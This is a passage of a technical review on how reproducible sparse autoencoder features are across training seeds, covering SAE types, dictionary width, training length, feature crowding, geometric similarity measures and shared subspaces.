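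ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct worse than TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity level. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off looks milder among SAEs with similar explained variance. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and 76.4% of its features are stable, compared with 61.9% for the TopK SAE. Its main disadvantage is that it is less sparse. The densest JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have equal explained variance, but the share of unstable features is three times as large in the TopK SAE.

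Within the TopK family, stability falls steadily as more features become active. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, they also found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. They suggest this is because the TopK function is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can replace one feature in the top $k$ with another, which they say may add to the local optima where training can end.

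Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They worked on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens, and tuned each SAE type for the highest agreement between seeds. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, above the ReLU SAE. The score is an average over all one-to-one pairs, which may explain part of the disagreement, because their ReLU SAE had many features that rarely fire and these lowered its average. They also give a theoretical argument for TopK and support it with a test on synthetic data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, where TopK recovered the directions with a score of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. In that test, though, they set the TopK SAE to the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Both results in favor of ReLU come from GPT-2, so it is unclear whether either ranking carries over to other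 models.

### Width and layer

A second table in Gerasimov and colleagues' paper covers TopK SAEs on three models, three layers each, at widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. Here are the narrowest and the widest:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 | Unstable, 65,536 | Stable, 16,384 | Stable, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
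| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The row for GPT-2 at layer 7 lists 8.0% of features as unstable and 44.7% as stable at the smaller width, while the table of SAE types lists 9.8% and 52.2% for nominally the same setting. This discrepancy is larger than several of the width effects, so it is safest to compare percentages within one table.

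Dictionary width has no consistent effect on the share of unstable features. As width grows, the share falls by more than half at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rises more than sevenfold at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, mostly in the last doubling of width, when it goes from 9.6% to 46.8%. Under-training is one possible explanation for this rise, since an apparent effect of width vanished with longer training in Liu's experiments on a larger Pythia model, but Gerasimov and colleagues' table doesn't have the data to test this. Depth has a clearer effect, at least in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, where later layers generally have fewer unstable features.

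A wider dictionary can contain many more stable features even if a smaller share of its features is stable. Even in the worst case, layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the number of stable features grows from about 8,400 to 20,700 as the width quadruples. The number grows at least 2.4-fold in all nine rows.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as they widened their Pythia-160M SAEs, and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues' results do not support that as a general rule, although the two studies examined different parts of the network and used different measures. Very small dictionaries do seem reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE from five seeds on activations for whole sentences. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a one-to-one match above 0.7.

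### Training length

Agreement between seeds rises with training, but it remained incomplete in the GPT-2 experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features dropped quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more slowly. More training seems to move features from intermediate to high stability, while a small group stays seed-dependent.

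As in Liu's experiments, SAEs reconstruct well long before their features agree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with small token budgets. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match the features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
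|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost no BatchTopK feature met the rule. These percentages may overestimate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. Independent initializations would almost never produce that in dictionaries of this size, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

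The lowest rates between seeds come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies language models before and after some of their weights are removed. It counts two features as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of the features in its TopK SAEs met this standard. Requiring mutual nearest neighbours is unlikely to explain such low rates by itself, because one-to-one matching hardly changed the result on GPT-2. The paper's explanation is that activations have many equivalent sparse decompositions. Short training is another possible explanation, since Ghosh and colleagues could match few BatchTopK features after 5 million tokens.

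### What stable and unstable features respond to

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones. In the main GPT-2 setting, they are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. Features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for the largest group, which fired 54 to 1,200 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features. Their synthetic experiments suggest that when an SAE is too small to represent all the concepts in its data, a disproportionate share of its features represent common concepts, leaving too few for the rare ones to be represented the same way in each run.

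How often a feature fires only partly predicts whether it returns under another seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features had partners in all eight other SAEs and the least active had none, but between these extremes, many unmatched features fired more often than fully matched ones.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then tested whether the description predicted which other texts activate it. They kept descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7 and counted the words in them. "Substring" occurs in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations.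 There are exceptions in both directions, such as a stable feature that responds to words starting with L. Still, GPT-5 sorted a balanced set of 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy, given only their descriptions.

A feature can have a clear description and still not reappear under another seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72, but its cosine similarity with the partner assigned to it in the other SAE was only 0.10. Features that recur in more SAEs have better descriptions on average, but many that occur in only one are also easy to interpret, so any single run misses some interpretable features.

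### What happens when they are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features contribute by setting some of each group's activations to zero and measuring the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often and seldom reach high values. On average, four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so in terms of frequency alone, the comparison favors finding an effect of the unstable group.

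They drew random sets of stable and unstable features, ten of each kind for each size, and removed each set from the reconstruction. They then measured the explained variance of the reduced reconstruction and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when that reconstruction replaced the original activations. Removing unstable features changed both measurements only slightly, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. Because removing features shrinks the reconstruction, they also ran a version that rescaled each reduced reconstruction to its original length.

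The SAE has only about 1,600 unstable features, so the experiment could remove at most about 400 stable ones for comparison, or roughly one in twenty. Even so, small sets of stable features mattered more than much larger sets of unstable ones.

One plausible explanation is that training determines the directions that matter most for the loss and leaves the rest to the starting weights. If so, features would be unstable because they matter little to reconstruction, and their instability would not show that they are noise. Gerasimov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that unstable features are noise. The unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, and after a little more training, some features in a dictionary assembled from recurring features drifted towards less reproducible directions.

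### The effect of shared data order

Both large seed studies kept the data order fixed across runs, which probably raises agreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) isolates the effect of order by training two SAEs from identical starting weights, with the data in a different order for each. It uses a strict cutoff, counting two features as a match only when the absolute value of their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. After 200 million activations, the share of features with a match had fallen from 100% to 30.0%. For pairs with different starting weights, the share had risen to 19.8% by the same point.

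The size of this effect at 0.7 is unknown and may depend on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features in smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 recurred across seeds. That work includes *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, where the seed also determined the training samples. So ReLU SAEs can agree closely without shared data, but for TopK SAEs, the mean reappearance probability of 0.75 is probably higher than fully independent runs would give.

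## Neighbourhoods and pairwise distances between features

A reappearance probability describes one feature, not its neighbours. Features with many close neighbours may be more or less likely to reappear than isolated ones, and a feature that reappears may have the same neighbours or different ones. Even if every neighbourhood stays the same, the distances between features that lie far apart may change. There is good evidence on crowding and rough evidence on the full set of distances, but apparently none on whether neighbours reappear together.

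### Measuring crowding, neighbour lists and distances

Lim and colleagues define the crowding of a feature as its mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

$$\text{crowding}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} e_i \cdot e_j ,$$

where $N_{10}(i)$ is the set of those ten neighbours. This takes only one trained SAE. A second one is needed only to find out whether the feature returns.

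To test whether neighbours return together, start with the $M$ features that have a one-to-one match, and let $\pi(i)$ be the match of feature $i$. List the $m$ nearest matched features of $i$ in the first dictionary, list the $m$ nearest matched features of $\pi(i)$ in the second, and count how many entries correspond:

$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{|\,\pi(N_m(i)) \cap N'_m(\pi(i))\,|}{m} .$$

If the second list were random, the average overlap would be $m/(M-1)$. For ten neighbours among 6,000 matched features, that is less than 0.002.

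In this invented example, six features lie in one plane, so one angle describes each feature's direction. No feature moves by more than 10° between the runs, so every matched pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

| Feature | Angle in run 1 | Angle in run 2 | Two nearest in run 1 | Two nearest in run 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 10° | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 25° | 25° | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
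| 3 | 50° | 42° | 2, 4 | 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 85° | 95° | 5, 3 | 5, 6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 110° | 112° | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 145° | 135° | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 1 |

The average overlap is 0.83, against a chance level of 0.4. Features 3 and 4 were neighbours in the first run, but they moved apart and are no longer on each other's lists. The score covers only matched features, so a neighbourhood with seven of its ten members unmatched could still score 1 on the other three. It therefore has to be read together with the match rate.

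Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares all the distances at once. For $M$ matched features, it lists the $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise distances in each dictionary, in the same order, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. For unit-length directions, the squared distance is $2 - 2\,e_i \cdot e_j$, so ranking pairs by distance reverses their ranking by cosine. RSA therefore depends only on the order of the cosines within each dictionary.

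In the example, RSA is 0.97, well above the neighbour-list overlap, because most of the 15 pairs are far apart in both runs. RSA gives every pair equal weight, and in a large dictionary only a tiny share of pairs are neighbours, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether neighbourhoods are preserved.

### Crowded features return more often

Lim and colleagues wanted to predict from a single training run which features would reappear in another. They trained TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-70m from three seeds, at three sparsity levels, for up to a billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match at 0.7 in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features that matched in only one, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features were stable.

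They then measured six statistics for each feature within a single run. Besides crowding, these were:

- activation frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature fires;
- mean activation, its average strength when it fires;
- reconstruction contribution, the rise in reconstruction error on those tokens if the feature is set to zero;
- encoder norm, the length of its encoder direction;
- encoder bias, which shifts the point at which it starts to fire.

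Lim and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the six statistics into one score. The score reached an AUROC of 0.869, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.867 |
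| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Encoder norm | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |

Crowding is the best single predictor, though only slightly ahead of reconstruction contribution. Removing it lowers the score by 0.032, so it carries information that the other statistics lack. Removing mean activation lowers the score just as much. Frequency adds nothing once the other five are known, even though Song and colleagues found that frequent features agree better across runs. The study excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, but at this sparsity level that removed only 2.7% of the dictionary.

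With 128 active features per token, the result was almost the same, at 0.863. With 256 it fell to 0.708, but 69% of the features in those SAEs never fired and only 3.4% were stable. Stricter labels improved the prediction. In a separate set of five seeds trained on 500 million tokens, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when a feature had to match in four other runs, instead of two, to count as stable.

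The relation also holds in other models. Lim and colleagues applied the classifier trained on Pythia-70m to features of three larger models, after rescaling each statistic to its spread in each new model.

| Target model | Training tokens | Classifier from Pythia-70m | Classifier trained on the target | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 1 billion | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410m | 500 million | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
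| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

The rescaling is essential for GPT-2. Without it, the AUROC is 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and dominates the other statistics. Crowding is again the best single predictor for GPT-2, though weaker, with an AUROC of 0.698.

Classifiers transfer much less well between stages of training. One fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same SAEs after a billion tokens, whereas a new classifier fitted and tested at 50 million tokens scored 0.937. The share of labelled features that were stable rose from 15% to 76% between the two stages, so the two classifiers were tested on very different populations.

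### Ruling out accidental matches

Crowding and the stability label are both computed from decoder cosines, so the link between them might be an artefact. A crowded feature might get a higher best cosine with any dictionary packed in the same way. Lim and colleagues tested this with the randomly rotated dictionaries described earlier. No matches at 0.7 remained after rotation, so they labelled the features with the highest best cosines as stable, keeping the proportion of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

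The rotation control cannot rule out local false matches, which can arise where crowded regions of the two dictionaries overlap. A feature in such a region has many candidates nearby, and one of them may pass the threshold without being its true counterpart. Rotation moves the two regions apart, so these false matches cannot occur in the control.

In practice, one feature can match several others when the dictionaries come from different methods. *Beyond SAEs* introduces ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. On Pythia-160M, a baseball feature in an ordinary ReLU SAE had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.79 with seven ConSDL features, which covered topics such as team names, pitching and field positions. All seven pass the usual threshold for a match, yet they fire on largely different tokens.

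Comparing activations can distinguish a feature's counterpart in another run from a feature that is merely nearby. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable feature with those of its best match in another run and found a median correlation of 0.90. The median was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the feature's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and a random feature of similar frequency. Agreement with the best match was highest in crowded regions, with a median of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding produced accidental matches. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 in both partner runs left the classifier's AUROC at 0.872.

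Crowding can also inflate agreement through duplicate features. When *Beyond SAEs* dropped a penalty discouraging features that are active on the same input from pointing in similar directions, both the average matched cosine between seeds and the number of duplicates rose. For the vision model CLIP, removing features that duplicated others at a cosine of 0.6 or more shrank the dictionary by 41% and lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.78. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their SAEs, so duplicates don't explain their result.

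These checks are strong evidence that crowded features return more often, at least in TopK SAEs that see the same data in the same order. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* showed that changing the order alone changes which features match. The main gap is that nobody has tested whether crowding still predicts stability when the order differs.

### Why crowding might help

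Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region would have room to rotate. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) support that intuition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, where they argue that many concepts lie along curves, which different runs can cover with differently placed features.

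Lim and colleagues favour the explanation that crowded regions hold important concepts, which many features represent in every run, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights. The strong result for reconstruction contribution fits this explanation, since this contribution directly measures how much a feature matters to the SAE's task. Lim and colleagues also compare their results to Gröger and colleagues' finding that different networks place the same inputs near one another, even where the networks' overall similarity disappears after calibration. They call this an analogy because those neighbourhoods consist of inputs rather than features.

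Their other explanation builds on the shared subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues. If a crowded region spans a subspace that every run recovers, some direction in that subspace will pass the threshold even if it is not the same feature. The activation correlations are evidence against this explanation for the features that match, because an arbitrary direction in the subspace would not fire on the same tokens.

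Crowded features also seem easier to use for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the multiple needed to raise the rate at which a model refuses requests by ten percentage points, and computed crowding over 50 neighbours instead of ten. In the language model Gemma-2 9B, more crowded features needed smaller multiples (rank correlation −0.546 over 73 features). The relation was weaker in Gemma-2 2B (−0.288 at the same layer) and Llama-3.1 8B (about −0.2).

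Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded features steer easily because of their neighbours, which is a simpler explanation than importance. Adding a direction to the activations also pushes along every direction close to it, so the neighbours add to a crowded feature's effect. The study compared features within single dictionaries and had no second seed, so it doesn't show that the features that steer easily are the ones that reappear across seeds.

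### Whether neighbours return together

No published study appears to have measured how much features' neighbour lists overlap between seeds. The "nearest neighbour overlap" in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* is the match rate for single features at a cosine of 0.9 and doesn't compare neighbour lists.

The crowding result makes it plausible that dense neighbourhoods survive better than sparse ones. Cosine is symmetric, so the close neighbours of a crowded feature have at least one close neighbour and tend to be crowded too. If crowded features return more often, the members of a dense neighbourhood should often return together. But their order of closeness could still change. At the usual threshold a direction can move by up to 45°, and in the invented example above, shifts of only 10° changed two of the six lists.

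The missing test would take little compute. For a dictionary of 8,192 features, it needs one table of cosines per run and a one-to-one matching, with no further training. Choosing a fair chance level is harder. Random neighbour lists would set it too low, because two runs whose features match well one by one must share many neighbours for that reason alone. A better control would rotate each feature by the angle it moved between runs, but in a random direction, and then recompute the neighbour overlap. Only an overlap above that level would show that neighbours move together.

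### Comparing whole dictionaries with SVCCA and RSA

Lan and colleagues made the earliest measurements of geometry across seeds, though they were mainly interested in whether different language models arrange their features alike. They pair each feature with the feature in the other SAE whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. They discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common. They also drop features that share a partner. They then compare the arrangement of the remaining pairs, which are 10% to 30% of the original pairs in most of their comparisons.

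They score the remaining pairs with RSA and with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). For SVCCA, the decoder directions of the paired features form the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with partners in the same row. The method has three steps:

1. It reduces each matrix to the dimensions along which the directions vary most.
2. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and one of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows, then for further such sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
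3. It averages the correlations.

An SVCCA score of 1 means that a linear map can turn one reduced set of directions into the other. The map may stretch and skew as well as rotate, so distances between features can change a great deal while SVCCA stays at 1. RSA does not allow this, which is one reason it gives much lower scores on the same pairs. For a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and one of Gemma-2 9B, Lan and colleagues report 0.70 for SVCCA and 0.195 for RSA, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the same two models and found similar peaks of 0.73 and 0.22.

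An RSA of 0.2 is far above chance but still weak, because the order of distances in one dictionary accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other's. Most pairs of features are close to perpendicular, and small shifts easily reorder their distances. Scores can be much higher within a narrow topic. Between a layer of Pythia-70m and one of Pythia-160m, 32 pairs of features for month names reached 0.76, though 228 pairs for words about time reached only 0.10.

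### Why the seed comparisons disagree

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs that differed only in their seed, on two models. For two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-70m, the same-layer score, which appears to be SVCCA, averaged 0.376. For two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features on a one-layer model trained on children's stories (TinyStories), SVCCA was 0.94, compared with 0.004 for random pairings. The discussion of the seed pairs relies on SVCCA and gives no RSA value, so it does not show how well the distances between features were preserved across seeds.

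They attribute the low Pythia score to short training. Their SAEs saw 100 million tokens, while a public set for the same model saw 8.2 billion, and filtering left only about 2% to 4% of the pairs in experiments with the shorter-trained SAEs. Short training probably lowered the score, but the TinyStories SAEs saw only about 123 million tokens (30,000 steps of 4,096), so the number of tokens alone cannot explain the gap. SAEs for a one-layer model of simple stories may need less data. The type of SAE may also matter. Ghosh and colleagues found far more agreement for ReLU than for BatchTopK at small training budgets, although their runs probably shared starting weights.

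The pairing step also affects the scores. In the TinyStories comparison, the SVCCA score was 0.73 before Lan and colleagues removed features that fire on full stops and padding. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead did not change the score. In one comparison of Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when they dropped features that shared a partner. These scores describe a selected part of each dictionary, and the selection differed between the two seed experiments.

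Dictionary width had less influence. TinyStories SAEs half as wide also scored 0.94 between seeds, and Lan and colleagues saw no clear trend when they compared Pythia SAEs of different widths. Filtering left under 4% of the pairs in those comparisons, so they could easily have missed a trend.

### How much of a score comes from single matches

Two SAEs trained on the same layer share a coordinate system, so features that match one by one preserve some geometry automatically. A simple model gives the size of this effect. Suppose every feature returns with cosine $c$ to its original and moves independently of all the others:

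$$e'_i = c\,e_i + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to $e_i$. The new cosine between two features is then about $c^2$ times the old one, plus noise with variance $(1-c^4)/d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the old cosines vary about as much as those of random directions, with variance $1/d$, the correlation between old and new cosines is $c^2$. It is higher if they vary more than that.

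The mean best cosine between Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70m runs was 0.79, so the model gives an RSA of about 0.62 or more even if no feature moved together with its neighbours. An RSA near 0.62 would add nothing to what the individual feature matches already show. For SVCCA, the model gives roughly $c$. In the TinyStories experiment, Lan and colleagues also paired features by decoder cosine. The average cosine was 0.9 and SVCCA was 0.92, close to what the individual matches imply. Their random-pairing baseline is too weak to show this.

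Scores between different models don't have this problem, because their decoder directions share no coordinates, so an RSA of 0.2 cannot come from directions that coincide. In that respect, the weak scores between Gemma models are better evidence of shared geometry than the high score between TinyStories seeds, though they come from comparing different models rather than different seeds.

A low RSA between two dictionaries also doesn't show that they differ in function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which can be solved exactly, and finds that RSA reliably tracks what a network computes only if the solution has a unique similarity table. When many tables are compatible with the same function, the RSA between networks that compute it varies unpredictably. SAE training doesn't determine a unique table of cosine similarities either, so two runs could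 reconstruct the activations equally well with quite different distances between their features.

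## Subspaces that recur when single directions do not

About a tenth of the features in the main GPT-2 seed study almost never reappear in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that every run still covers the region these features occupy, but with a different set of directions each time. A related account concerns concepts that lie on curves, such as the days of the week. An SAE may need several features to cover one of these curves. On either account, different runs can cover the same region with different features.

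### Many sets of directions for one subspace

In the earlier three-feature example, dictionary B was dictionary A rotated by 60° within its plane, and the highest cosine similarity between a direction in A and one in B was 0.5. Both dictionaries can still represent every point in the plane with non-negative weights, because every point lies between two directions of each dictionary. When different sets of directions can describe the same subspace, this is called basis ambiguity.

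Whether the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 detects a rotation depends on how closely the directions are spaced. If four directions 90° apart rotate by 45°, the worst case, each has a cosine of 0.707 with its nearest match, so all four just pass. With six evenly spaced directions, the best cosine is at least 0.87 after any rotation. Three evenly spaced directions fail in only about a quarter of random rotations. Features that could rotate freely in a shared plane would therefore match most of the time, and when they did, none would count as unstable.

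A direction drawn at random from a shared subspace is less likely to lie close to a given direction in it when the subspace has more dimensions. The table gives the chance that the two have a cosine of at least 0.7, and the chance that at least one of 100 random directions meets that threshold.

| Dimensions of the shared subspace | One random direction | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | almost 100% |
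| 3 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2% |

Basis ambiguity can therefore explain features that almost never match only if the shared subspace has many dimensions or holds few features.

The training loss must also allow more than one choice of directions. In a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint, the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so good reconstruction determines only the subspace. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the training procedure then determines the mixing, and therefore whether distances agree between runs. An SAE has much less freedom to mix features, because its activations cannot be negative and only a few features may be active at once. How much freedom remains depends on how the activations are distributed in the subspace.

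Suppose an SAE has seven directions spaced evenly around a plane and can use only one per input. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, the mean squared error is 0.064 regardless of how the directions are rotated. If the activations instead sit at seven evenly spaced points on the circle, the error is zero when the directions point at them and 0.19 when the directions point halfway between them. The reconstruction loss would then strongly favor the same seven directions in every training run.

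### The effective rank of unstable features

To measure how many dimensions a group of features occupies, Gerasimov and colleagues put their decoder directions into the columns of a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the group extends along a series of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

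If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly $r$. It falls when the group extends much further along some axes than along others. Three directions at 120° in a plane have an effective rank of 2.

A larger group tends to have a higher effective rank, so they compared sets of equal size, drawing random subsamples from the larger sets. These are the averages over 96 seeds, for GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream:

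| Reappearance probability of the features | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| at most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| at least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| at least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

Random directions would also have an effective rank below the full dimension. By a standard result on random matrices, the effective rank is about 0.81 of the dimension for 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, and about 0.93 for 1,600. The stable features may therefore be nearly as spread out as random directions, while the unstable ones are more concentrated.

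Features concentrated to this degree can still be far apart. Among 1,600 random directions in 450 dimensions, a typical direction's highest cosine with any other would be only about 0.16. The result is therefore compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding, on another model, that unstable features tend to have no close neighbours.

### Carrying a subspace from one seed to another

A low effective rank in every run does not show that the runs share a subspace. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ main axes of the unstable features in one SAE, $a$, and projected the unstable features of another SAE, $s$, onto them:

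$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert^2},$$

where $P_a(r)$ is the projection onto the axes from $a$. Decoder directions have length one, so this is the average share of squared length that the features of $s$ keep. They compared it with the share that the features of $s$ keep when projected onto their own $r$ main axes, which is the highest possible value. Averaged over pairs of seeds, axes from another run did nearly as well as a run's own axes, for unstable features as well as stable ones.

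This is less striking because the subspace is so large. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures on average $r/768$ of the squared length of any set of directions, so 500 random dimensions would capture 65%. A direction that keeps 65% of its squared length has a cosine of 0.81 with its projection, so a typical random direction would count as a match under the threshold used for single features. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space also share at least 232 dimensions.

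If the unstable features of different runs lay in unrelated subspaces, the cross-seed curve would follow the straight line $r/768$, well below each run's own curve. The cross-seed curve instead nearly coincides with each run's own curve, so the subspaces overlap more than chance would predict. The test does not show whether this overlap is specific to unstable features or comes from the overall shape of the activations.

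That shape could produce the agreement by itself, since all 96 SAEs train on the same activations. Features that contribute little to reconstruction may lie mainly where the activations vary little, and those directions are the same for every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing how to make SAEs more stable. They trained SAEs with a loss that gives more weight to errors along low-variance directions. Increasing that weight could reduce instability, but it made explained variance much lower. They also suggest that the low-rank regions may reflect known properties of transformers, such as attention outputs that use only some of the available dimensions.

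Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first would project the unstable features of one run onto the main axes of an equally large random sample of features from another run. If the projections kept as much squared length as before, the unstable features would have no subspace of their own. The second would repeat the test on SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, as Li did for matched features in vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues report a random baseline for the subspaces in their synthetic model, but none for GPT-2.

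### A classifier that transfers between seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues ran another test whose result is harder to attribute to covariance. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish unstable features from all others by their decoder directions, then applied it unchanged to an SAE trained with another seed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that are flagged, was about 0.73 for features with no match in any other run and 0.67 for features with a reappearance probability of at most 0.1. The scores were almost the same on both seeds. Flagging every feature would score about 0.18 if a tenth of them were unstable.

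Unlike the subspace test, the classifier is sensitive to the sign of a direction. A subspace that contains $e$ also contains $-e$, but a linear classifier that flags $e$ will normally reject $-e$. The classifier therefore shows that unstable features lie towards the same side of activation space in every run. Covariance does not distinguish $e$ from $-e$, so it cannot explain this by itself, at least if the activations are centred at zero during training, as they approximately were here.

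A common component might be enough to explain the result. Many unstable features respond to word beginnings and other fragments, and if their directions all share a small component along a direction for word fragments, a linear classifier can use it. This component would be real structure that recurs across seeds, but it would not show that the features are interchangeable sets of directions for the same subspace.

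### A synthetic dictionary with a shared plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether basis ambiguity can produce unstable features by building synthetic data from known directions. Their dictionary has 100 directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 are generic and 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight directions chosen at random. They trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds.

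The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly in every run. The features that corresponded to the plane had an average reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and resembled the true directions less. As a group, however, they had a lower effective rank than the other features, and their subspaces matched across seeds clearly better than random subspaces did. The same pattern held for other subspace dimensions and sparsity levels.

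The experiment shows that an SAE can find a subspace without finding the directions in it, but it is an imperfect model of GPT-2. A feature with a probability of 0.25 would not count as unstable in GPT-2, where the limit is 0.05. A simple rotation within the plane also cannot explain the low probability, because as few as four evenly spaced directions would still match after any rotation. The learned features must either point partly out of the plane, perhaps by mixing with generic directions, or cluster within it. The plane also takes up only 2 of 32 dimensions, whereas the unstable features of GPT-2 have an effective rank of well over half the space.

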